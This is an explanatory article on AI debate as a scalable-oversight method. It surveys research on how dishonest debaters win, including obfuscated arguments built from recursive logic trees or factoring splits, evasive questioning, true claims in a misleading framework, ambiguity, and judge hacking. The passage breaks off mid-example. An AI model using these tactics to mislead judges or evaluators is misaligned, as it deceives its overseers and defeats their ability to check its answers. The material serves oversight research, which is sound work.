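# How dishonest debaters win: obfuscated arguments and other tactics in AI debate experiments

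## What is AI debate, and when does a dishonest debater win?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks the winner. The winner receives a reward, and training on that reward makes the winning behaviour more common. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI, and researchers at New York University, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute have since tested or extended it. The method depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones. It fails if debaters can reliably win with false answers, so it matters how often they do this and what tactics they use.

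AI debate was proposed to address the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to give accurate feedback to a system that knows or can do more than its supervisor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of fine-tuning language models, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that rate well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Debate adds a second system that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes.

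### The 2018 proposal

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bob seems to be ahead because Bali is warmer. Then Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

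The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. The full case for the right answer is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to show anyone, but if both debaters pick their strongest move each time, the path they take is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's opening move can still watch two professionals play on from it and count the score. Short statements also help protect the judge from manipulation, which would take several statements, so the opponent can point out the attempt in between.

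Narrowing a large dispute to one small sub-claim is called recursion. For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks the false part, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge can then settle a claim about a million numbers by adding a few figures and checking whether that one number is prime.

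Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a single worked-out answer quickly can supervise problems in the class NP. If two debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which contains every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. They offer this only as an analogy, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The prime example depends on Bob knowing which half is false, but a real Bob might know that the total is wrong without knowing where the error is. This makes obfuscated arguments possible. An obfuscated argument is so large that neither debater can feasibly find its flawed steps, although both know that its conclusion is false.

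### What training would reward

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, not as a way to question finished ones. Copies of one model argue both sides and improve against each other, a procedure called self-play that had already produced superhuman Go programs. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

Debate therefore depends on which behaviour the reward favours in the long run. This behaviour is called a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do better by changing its own strategy alone. The hope is that in every such equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues rest the usefulness of the approach on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

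The claim is often stated more loosely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), for instance, gives the central assumption as that telling the truth is easier for the agent than lying. The original wording is better, because a lie can be very easy to tell and still lose if it is refuted. To refute a lie, the honest debater has to find the flaw, and the judge has to recognise it as a flaw when it is pointed out. A dishonest debater can win by preventing either.

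A dishonest win is a debate in which the judge sides with the debater arguing against the correct verdict. In training, the verdict determines the reward, so a dishonest win rewards the dishonest debater and penalizes the honest one. A few such verdicts are noise, but training can find and strengthen a dishonest tactic that works repeatedly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debate as a formal game in which the judge is a fixed part of the rules, not a player. On that view, the judge's weaknesses are also part of the rules, and debaters who get better at the game may get better at exploiting them.

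In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe enough for use inside an AI company. Their argument requires a game in which no dishonest answer would earn more than an honest one when both debaters play their best strategies. This must hold for debaters with realistic computing power. They accept a small share of errors where single mistakes do little damage and training continues during use. A reliable way for dishonest debaters to win might therefore undermine the proposal, though a handful of dishonest wins in an experiment would not.

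### Assigned sides and chosen sides

The 2018 rules let both debaters choose what to argue for, even if they choose the same thing, so neither has to lie. Experimenters often assign the sides anyway, and Irving and colleagues did so in their own first tests, making one debater honest and the other a liar. Human debaters who chose freely might both tell the truth out of habit, and then the experiment would not test lying. Irving and colleagues reasoned that if the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play optimally would end up honest. A loss to an assigned liar only shows that a winning lie exists, not whether a model free to choose would look for it.

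"Honest" and "dishonest" therefore describe a debater's position in the debate, regardless of what the debater believes. A debater who sincerely defends a wrong answer is on the dishonest side.

Later experiments assigned sides less strictly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer the model would have given if asked directly and the other argues for the opposite answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) went further by using a proposer, which writes and defends its own solution, and a critic, which may agree or disagree with it.

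Whether a debater is assigned a wrong answer or chooses one itself affects what kind of lie the judge sees. A debater assigned a wrong answer may have to defend something silly, because the assignment doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Kenton and colleagues also caution that the models in their 2024 experiments had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. When a model chooses a wrong answer itself, it has at least found that answer convincing, and the question is probably harder. Neither setup perfectly represents a model that has learned through training which lies are rewarded.

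### Consultancy and hidden information

Researchers test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced. A single consultant argues for one of two answers, and the judge may ask questions but hears no opponent. The consultant has a 50 per cent chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which an expert actively misleads half the time. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge got as much argument per round as in a debate.

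Consultancy is fairly easy to beat because it makes the harsh assumption that half of all consultants are wrong. In "open consultancy", the consultant picks its own answer, which is closer to how people use AI systems. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side, but neither consultant has replied to the other. Comparing debate with double consultancy isolates the effect of refutation. If judges are equally accurate with both, they gained from seeing both cases, and the attacks on the opponent's case did little.

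Experimenters also need debaters with an advantage over the judge. This was hard to arrange in 2018, when AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving debaters more information instead of relying on better reasoning. Under this information asymmetry, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. Each debater could show the judge up to 250 characters of certified quotations per turn, so a full round revealed at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story.

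Other experiments hide no information from the judge and rely on a gap in ability instead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a strong model for both debaters, with non-experts or mostly weaker models as judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes both setups, hidden information and unequal ability, from a third in which debaters and judge have the same ability and information.

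The tactics available to a dishonest debater depend on how much of the problem the judge can see. If the text is hidden from the judge, the debater can quote real passages that favour the wrong answer and leave out the ones that refute it. Selective quoting is much less effective when the judge can see the whole problem, such as a piece of code, so the debater needs another tactic. A tactic that is common in one set-up may therefore have been unavailable in another.

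### Counting dishonest wins

When one debater is assigned the true answer and the other a false one, the dishonest debater's win rate equals the judge's error rate. Suppose the judge picks the true answer in 80 of 100 such debates. The judge's accuracy is then 80 per cent, the honest debater has won 80 debates and the dishonest debater has won 20. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, counts wins in the same way.

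Those 20 wins mean little without a comparison. A judge who guessed at random would let the dishonest debater win about 50 times. If the judge would have answered 85 questions correctly without help, the debate made the judge less accurate, even though the honest debater won 80 times.

In consultancy, not every error is a dishonest win, because the judge can also err by disbelieving an honest consultant. Suppose that in 100 sessions, 50 consultants argue for the true answer and 50 for the false one. The judge errs 30 times, believing 20 of the dishonest consultants and disbelieving 10 of the honest ones. The error rate is 30 per cent, but the dishonest consultants won 20 of their 50 sessions, or 40 per cent.

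In a debate between a proposer and a critic, a dishonest debater can win in two ways. A dishonest proposer wins when the judge accepts a wrong solution, and a dishonest critic wins when the judge rejects a correct solution because of a false attack. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the critic attacks all 100.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 correct solutions | 51 | 9 (dishonest critic wins) |
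| 40 wrong solutions | 10 (dishonest proposer wins) | 30 |

The judge errs 19 times in 100. The proposer persuades the judge to accept 10 of the 40 wrong solutions (25 per cent), and the critic persuades the judge to reject 9 of the 60 correct ones (15 per cent). The overall error rate of 19 per cent doesn't show this difference, and a single figure can mislead badly when most solutions are correct. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 90 per cent accurate, even though every wrong solution wins. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues give equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use a correlation measure that includes all four cells of such a table.

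If the critic is free to agree with the proposer, it may endorse a wrong solution. When the judge then accepts that solution, the judge has made an error and the proposer has won dishonestly. But the error didn't result from a failed refutation, because no honest debater argued against the solution.

Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong solution more harmful than rejecting a correct one, because the first teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds reward from good work. That is right for the proposer, whose answers people will eventually use, but it understates the harm of wrongful rejection if the critic is also in training, because the critic can be rewarded for a false attack. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer receives *r*, the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*.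 If a correct solution gets six votes, the proposer earns 0.75, and a critic who attacked it falsely still earns 0.25 even though it lost. One model plays both roles, so whatever it learns from the false attack goes into the same network that writes the solutions.

A count of wins and losses misses such partial successes, and it doesn't show how the liar won. Suppose that Bali is the wrong destination and Bob wins with it anyway. Alice may not have thought of the passport, or the turn limit may have cut off her reply. Bob may have quoted a genuine brochure but left out the page about the monsoon. The judge may have wanted a beach holiday from the start, or may tend to believe whoever sounds more certain. Carro and colleagues call exploiting such biases judge hacking. Or Bob may have built a case so large that Alice knew it was wrong somewhere but couldn't find the flaw. Each of these counts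 as one dishonest win, but they need different fixes. A more skilled Alice would remember the passport, and a longer debate would give her time to mention it. Neither is likely to help much in the last case, because Bob can't find the flaw either.

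## What is an obfuscated argument?

Anyone who sees a short proof that 1 = 2 knows it contains a mistake before finding it. Finding the mistake usually takes a minute, because the proof has only a few lines and one of them divides by zero. In a debate with an obfuscated argument, Alice, the honest debater, is in the same position, but Bob, the dishonest one, has given an argument too long to search. Alice knows that Bob's conclusion is false, often for a good reason of her own, but neither of them can say which step is wrong.

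Researchers at OpenAI ran into the problem while holding debates between people about physics questions. *Writeup*, an early 2020 account of that work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, called it the long computation problem. Their rules at the time treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so Bob could benefit from any argument too big for either side to understand. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano gave the problem its present name and a definition in *Debate update*. They credit Geoffrey Irving and others with raising the general worry years earlier, and they added the observation that people arguing in ordinary language can often build such arguments.

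### The conditions

In an obfuscated argument, the debaters know that the conclusion is false but not where the argument fails. This is plausible because even experts often can't spell out why they are sure of an answer. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent sure of far more answers than they could support, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson could check at every step. The expert relies on concepts and experience that the layperson lacks. A language model might reach answers in a similar way, through shortcuts learned from data, and those shortcuts may not help it find the flaw in an argument that relies on different reasoning.

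An obfuscated argument must be wrong in only a few places, and those few errors must be enough to make it fail. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why the number of errors matters. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Bob says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of his 66 are wrong. If Alice checks one of the 66 at random, she has about a one in four chance of catching a lie, and twenty checks will almost certainly expose him. But if Bob says 50 instead of 66, a single bad paper among the 50 is enough to overturn the claim, and Alice may have to check every one to find it.

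The argument must also be too large to search by any simple method, and neither debater can know where the flaws are. Alice's best reply is then that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which sounds weak. The flaws only need to be few relative to the size of the argument. Barnes and colleagues point out that whenever Alice has to choose blindly between two halves of an argument, the half she picks contains, on average, half of the remaining errors. If an argument contained a thousand errors, she would have only about a one in a thousand chance of reaching one after twenty blind choices.

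Barnes and Christiano's last condition is that Alice cannot convince the judge that a flaw in her own argument, if there were one, would have been found. Her arguments can be long and fragile too, and Bob can attack one by insisting that it is wrong somewhere while admitting that he can't say where. If Alice could persuade the judge that Bob would have found any mistake by now, the judge would have a reason to believe her unrefuted argument that doesn't apply to Bob's. She may fail to persuade the judge because the claim isn't true, because she doesn't know whether it is, or because she knows it from working through many similar problems but has no way to get this across in a debate.

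Later statements of the problem tend to leave this condition out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a claim broken into sub-claims, one of which is false, where neither debater knows which one and the opponent can only guess. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a dishonest debater who can use a computationally efficient strategy to force the honest one to solve an intractable problem to win. These shorter versions suit theorems about debate, where the judge has no background knowledge to fall back on. Judges in experiments do have some, so the 2020 definition is better for classifying real debates.

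### A number too large to factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. It does, and a computer can establish this quickly without finding them, because there are tests that every prime passes and RSA-2048 fails. For instance, if *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5.

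Alice reports that RSA-2048 fails a test of this sort. She then proves in two steps that the test is always right when it calls a number composite. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies this result. Bob picks a number X and also argues in two steps. He claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and concludes that it has no prime factors.

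At least one of Bob's steps is false. Alice would have to factor RSA-2048 to reliably say which one, and she can't. Bob can make the same claim about her proof, that one of the steps must be wrong but he doesn't know which.

Alice can in fact answer Bob's opening split, because a number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and RSA-2048 also has one that is larger. Bob's first claim is false if X is above the square root, and his second is false if X is below it. But once the dispute has narrowed to a range that she knows contains one of the primes, she has to guess each time Bob splits it. After twenty guesses she has about one chance in a million of still being on the branch that holds the factor. Twenty splits were enough to settle the prime-counting debate of 2018, but there the challenger always knew which half was wrong. Here the judge ends up checking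 Bob's claim that no number in some narrow range divides RSA-2048, and finds that it is true.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives a flatter version, in which Bob divides the numbers up to RSA-2048 into a great many intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factors. At most two of these claims are false. Checking them all would expose him, but Barnes and Christiano note that anyone with enough computing power to do that could skip the debate, because both sides could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

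Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this particular argument would defeat a debate, however. Alice might well convince the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If her proof contained a mistake, someone would probably have found it, whereas nobody's failure to find the factors isn't evidence of anything. The example therefore fails the last condition, and judges could learn to reject arguments of this style. Barnes and Christiano worry about cases without such a clear warning sign, and they mention that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

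*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a more direct way to catch Bob. Alice multiplies two large primes of her choice and gives the product to a fresh copy of Bob that has not seen the debate. If the copy says an interval contains no factors, but one of her primes lies in it, she has shown that Bob claims knowledge he doesn't have. This works only if the copy can't tell her planted problem from the real one. In the comments on the post, a reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Bob only if the two problems could be shown to be similarly hard, and that nobody yet knew how to make that precise. Planting a problem isn't always possible either. For some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that is hard to reverse, producing even one solved example is hard.

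### Building one out of logic

The factoring example relies on a peculiarity of certain numbers. A second construction by Barnes and Christiano starts from any false claim. Call the claim F. Bob picks another claim, A, that has a 50 per cent chance of being true as far as either debater can tell, and asserts two things:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "if A, then F". In logic, this is false only when A is true and F is false. Claims (1) and (2) together imply F, so the reasoning is valid. But F is false, so exactly one of the two claims must be false. It is (1) if A is false and (2) if A is true.

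Alice challenges him, and Bob now has to support both claims. For (1) he picks a new toss-up claim, B, and for (2) another one, C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair implies the claim above it. There are four cases to check:

| A | B or C | The only false sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| true | C true | (2.1) |
| true | C false | (2.2) |
| false | B true | (1.1) |
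| false | B false | (1.2) |

In the top row, A is true, so (1.1) and (1.2) both end in a true statement and are therefore true. A ⇒ F is false, because A is true and F is false. Claim (2.1) is therefore false, since it leads from a true statement, C, to a false one. Claim (2.2) is true because it starts from (2.1), and an "if" statement with a false first part is true. In the second row, C is false, so (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false, since it now leads from a true statement to a false one. In the bottom two rows, A ⇒ F is true, which makes both (2.1) and (2.2) true, and the same reasoning makes one of (1.1) and (1.2) false. If the toss-ups are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter.

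The sub-claims take this clumsy form so that a true claim always gets two true supports and a false claim gets exactly one false support. If Bob had instead supported A with plain B and "B ⇒ A", a true A might have come with a false B, and errors would have multiplied as the tree grew.

Bob can repeat this as often as he likes. After ten rounds of splitting, the tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves (the claims at the bottom), and one of them is false. If the judge checks 20 different leaves at random, the chance of finding the false one is 20/1,024, or just under 2 per cent. The judge would have to check 512 leaves for an even chance of finding it. After another ten rounds, there are more than a million leaves, and a judge who checks 20 would find the error about once in 50,000 debates.

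This calculation assumes that nobody can do better than checking at random, which the logic alone doesn't guarantee. If Alice could find out whether A is true, she would know which half of the tree contains the error. Settling B or C would tell her which quarter, and ten such answers would identify the false leaf. So Bob needs claims that neither debater can settle, even though the judge can check the leaves he builds from them. Factoring has this property, because checking a huge range for factors is infeasible while checking a tiny range is quick. If the argument is in ordinary language, Bob also needs sub-claims that sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano report doing this for physics questions.

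Better debate rules can't always reduce the number of checks. Li and colleagues measure how easily errors in the sub-claims overturn the claim they support, using a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ. It is about 4 when Bob says that two thirds of the papers support him, which matches Alice's one chance in four of picking a bad one. It is 2 for a claim that needs both of two sub-claims to be true. If the best available breakdown of a question has *d* levels, each with sensitivity ρ, any debate procedure needs on the order of ρ*ᵈ* queries to have a fair chance of finding a false sub-claim. For ten levels of paired claims, that is about 2¹⁰ queries, or the entire tree. The proof assumes that a procedure can only query human judgement and read the answers, without using any further structure in that judgement. It also doesn't rule out another argument about the same question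 that is less sensitive to errors.

### What the judge sees

Suppose Alice defends a true claim with a tree of the same size, in which all 1,024 leaves are true. The judge checks 20 of them and finds nothing wrong. The same check of Bob's tree would also find nothing wrong 98 per cent of the time. A judge who initially thought the tree was equally likely to be honest or dishonest should now be 50.5 per cent confident that it is honest. Even 512 checks that found no error would raise this only to two thirds.

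The debaters' remarks don't help much, since in both cases one debater says errors are unlikely and the other insists there must be one. Barnes and Christiano considered whether the shape of the argument might expose Bob, since his tree doesn't show how he came to believe anything. But Alice's tree may not reflect her thinking either. She may have seen the answer by intuition and then had to build a step-by-step version for the judge. Like Bob's argument, that version can be long and can be invalidated by a single error.

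The judge cannot solve this problem with a general policy either. If every unrefuted argument wins, obfuscated arguments win too. If a critic's doubts are enough to defeat a large argument, Bob can defeat Alice's true claims by doubting them. If the judge declares a draw, true and false claims get the same result, and Barnes and colleagues described forcing a draw as a way for the dishonest side to exploit long arguments.

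### How much debate can settle

The 2018 complexity theory result that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Obfuscated arguments don't exist for such debaters, because they can search any tree of arguments to the bottom.

In early 2020 Barnes and colleagues extended the problems debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. NEXP contains problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. For example, a question that takes 100 symbols to state might need a proof of 2¹⁰⁰ symbols. Nobody could write that down, but copies of Bob that can't communicate have to answer questions about the proof as though a single fixed version existed. Without cross-examination, debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because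 anyone with enough memory for one transcript could work through every possible debate in turn and see who wins. The NEXP result also requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can only be trusted with problems in a much more limited class called MA (Merlin-Arthur). In MA, Merlin provides one proof of manageable length, and Arthur checks it using limited computing power and random coin flips. The intuition is that if Alice can run her method for attacking Bob's argument with limited computing power, Arthur can run it without her. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives a similar formal result, that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be replaced by an exchange with a single prover and the same guarantees. MA is essentially NP with coin flips allowed, and a judge can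 supervise NP problems without debate, so most of the hoped-for benefit of a second debater is lost.

Debate can still save a great deal of human effort, because Arthur stands for the computing power available to the debaters, not for a human judge. In the basic procedure that *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the human judges that step alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge may need to read very little. For problems in a slightly extended version of PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits. But obfuscated arguments work because Alice can't find the wrong step to point to, not because they exhaust the judge.

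A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, and then letting each quote from the other's. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined running debates in practice. But the method only covers arguments short enough to write out, which is the limit MA describes.

### Tactics that resemble obfuscation

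Alice can look equally helpless when she knows exactly what is wrong, and ambiguity is one cause. To adapt an example from Barnes and colleagues, suppose Bob says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, he has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, his second figure is wrong, because only 7 is left. Bob leaves the meaning open until he sees which part Alice attacks, and she has to make him commit to one meaning within a tight word limit. Cross-examination was meant to solve this problem.

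A hidden fact causes a different kind of deadlock. Irving and colleagues remark that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. If both debaters saw it, Alice knows which of Bob's statements is the lie. More time to search his argument would not help her, because all she lacks is a way to show the judge the coin.

Length alone doesn't make an argument obfuscated either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss a programming debate in which the coder must document how and why every piece of the code works. This would be a huge burden on the coder and tedious for the reviewer, who could nevertheless work through the documentation and point to a line that is wrong. An honest debater can also know every rebuttal but run out of turns. In the formal model of *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a dishonest debater can stall by raising an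 unlikely problem, which the honest debater must use a round to cancel with an equally unlikely fix. In a worse version, one such argument takes several rounds to explain away, and the judge may run out of patience and go with a first impression. A few extra rounds would solve this problem for the honest debater, but they would be almost useless against an obfuscated argument unless there were nearly as many rounds as steps in the argument.

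Finally, Alice may lose even when the argument isn't too hard to refute and she has explained its flaw clearly. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They also imagine a judge who hears two points from the same debater, one moving and one weak. The opponent shows that the weak one was misleading, which under the rules of debate should be enough to win, but the judge still goes with the moving one.

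### A test for observed cases

A reader can ask five questions about a debate transcript. A dishonest debater's win or draw is due to an obfuscated argument only if all five answers are yes.

1. Is the conclusion false? An official answer key doesn't always settle this. While constructing dishonest arguments, Barnes and colleagues discovered that some of their questions were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for another answer.

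2. Does the honest side know that it is false? An experimenter may have told a debater which answer to defend, and the debater may have no grounds of its own for believing it. If neither side knows the truth, the debate was beyond both of them and the liar didn't exploit anything.

3. Was the flaw infeasible for that side to locate? This is the hardest to establish, because failing to find a flaw before the clock runs out isn't enough. It would be much better evidence if equally capable people searched for far longer and also failed, or if finding the flaw would amount to solving a problem known to be hard, such as factoring. If a colleague spots the error over coffee, the honest debater missed it. And if the dishonest debater knew where it was all along, the argument may still have been effective, but it doesn't fit the 2020 definition.

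4. Did the judge lack any other ground for discounting the argument? The RSA-2048 argument gets this far and fails here, because the judge can learn that nobody should expect to find the factors. A short, convincing argument for the true answer might also give the judge enough reason to discount a long one against it.

5. Did the dishonest debater win or force a draw because of this? Barnes and Christiano concede that in free-form debates the benefit of obfuscation is hard to see, because a dishonest debater there can also be ambiguous, steer attention away from weak points or deliberately misread the opponent. If the judge would have ruled the same way with the long argument struck from the transcript, one of those tactics won the debate.

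## Which dishonest tactics worked in OpenAI's physics debates?

The OpenAI team that named obfuscated arguments encountered several simpler tactics first. The team held debates among themselves and with contractors, studied how the dishonest side had won with a wrong answer, and changed the rules to prevent it. Barnes and colleagues describe the debates of late 2019, and Barnes and Christiano list the fixes the team had made by December 2020.

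In these debates, people who were good at physics stood in for highly capable models, and judges who were not good at physics stood in for human supervisors. The team compared supervising such models to paying a physicist according to how good her answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and wrong answers. A procedure that gets honest answers from experts might also work for models. If nobody can find one, training superhuman models on open-ended questions will probably be hard too.

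### The questions and the judges

Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of physics but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the meltwater weighs as much as the ice did. The team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but it preferred physics because the debaters had to use concepts unfamiliar to the judge.

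A good question had to fool attentive judges but not the debaters, and it couldn't be settled by a single argument. The debaters also had to understand why the answer was right, which ruled out a question about slinkies. Videos showed clearly what the toy does, but the team couldn't find a convincing explanation.

At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation for either a right or a wrong answer. The workers tended to rush, but careless judging was not the whole explanation for the unreliable results. The debates stayed unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour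 on the task.

The team dropped the statistical comparison and instead aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They also wanted participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. This made testing faster, because a few visible failures were enough to reject a set of rules.

The design of these debates limits what anyone can conclude from the results. The team reported no comparison with how the judges would have done unaided, and it deliberately looked for questions that were "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". Dishonest wins on such questions are good evidence that a tactic can work, but little evidence of how often it would work on an ordinary set of questions.

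### Evading questions and playing for time

Debate is supposed to narrow down to the flaw in Bob's argument. In free-text debates, Bob could often prevent this by ignoring Alice's questions, pretending to misunderstand them or complaining that they were too vague to answer.

In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and whether the overall density was constant, then asked why two cases with different densities should have the same answer. According to Barnes and colleagues, he was pretending not to understand to gain time and take control of the debate. A judge who doesn't know physics could easily mistake the reply for a reasonable request for clarification. Judges also lost track of which objections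 a debater had answered, and many debates ended with each side repeating the most appealing part of its case.

More careful reading wouldn't necessarily help. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Barnes gave the example of listening to two physicists argue about a problem you don't understand. Each says the other has made a mistake, and you can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. But the physicists can, so the rules should let them use that knowledge to direct the debate.

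The team therefore replaced free text with structured rounds and explicit recursion. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, totaling at most 250 characters. Each then gets another 250 characters to object to the other's argument. A debater can either concede an objection, which then becomes part of their own argument, or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. The debate stops when it reaches a maximum depth or when no challenged objections remain, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

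Under these rules, Bob must either concede an objection or accept that the entire debate may depend on it. The team made its 2019 tests harder for the honest side by letting the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection came next.

The team also changed the judges' instructions, telling them to assume that one debater never lies or misleads. A debater caught lying should therefore lose, and any claim that both debaters accept counts as true. Looking for a lie is much easier than weighing two large arguments. In training, both debaters might lie, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for optimal play as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They were less sure that a model would learn to be honest this way. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a model gains nothing by becoming slightly less dishonest.

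The researchers also hadn't worked out what a judge should infer when nobody objects to a claim. They told judges to assume that there was no obvious objection, but admitted that this was probably wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning should raise any objection that gives him a better chance, whether or not he believes it. A judge therefore has to interpret an objection or a concession in light of how desperate the debater is.

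### True claims in a misleading framework

Dishonest debaters could also win without making a false claim in any individual step. Barnes and colleagues found that they often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer.

An argument of this kind about the ice cube might go as follows. The air bubble makes the ice float higher than solid ice would, so more of it is above the surface. When the ice melts, everything above the surface ends up in the water, so the level must rise. This conclusion ignores that ice shrinks when it melts, and that the meltwater exactly fills the space the underwater part of the ice cube took up. But all of Bob's claims before the conclusion are true, so if Alice has to pick one of them to dispute, she won't find a false one.

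The debater who set the framework first seemed to have an advantage. The honest debater did worse when it could only attack a compelling dishonest argument than when it presented its own. The team therefore made the rounds symmetrical, so both debaters present a case at the same time and each attacks the other's.

This gives Alice room for her own explanation, but it doesn't give her a false claim to attack. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added a question to every round, asking which answer to the main question is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. They call this meta-debate. Alice can make this question the subject of the next round and argue there that Bob's facts don't support his conclusion. She would still have to explain the melting in a few short claims, and since the new question is quite broad, the debate may need several more rounds to reach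 something a layperson can judge.

### What does "the iceberg's displacement" mean?

Structured rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem because a debater with 250 characters has to describe unfamiliar concepts briefly. Bob can wait until Alice attacks to choose a meaning, as with the primes "between" 5 and 10. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a weaker one when challenged.

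The team's main example involves an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues:

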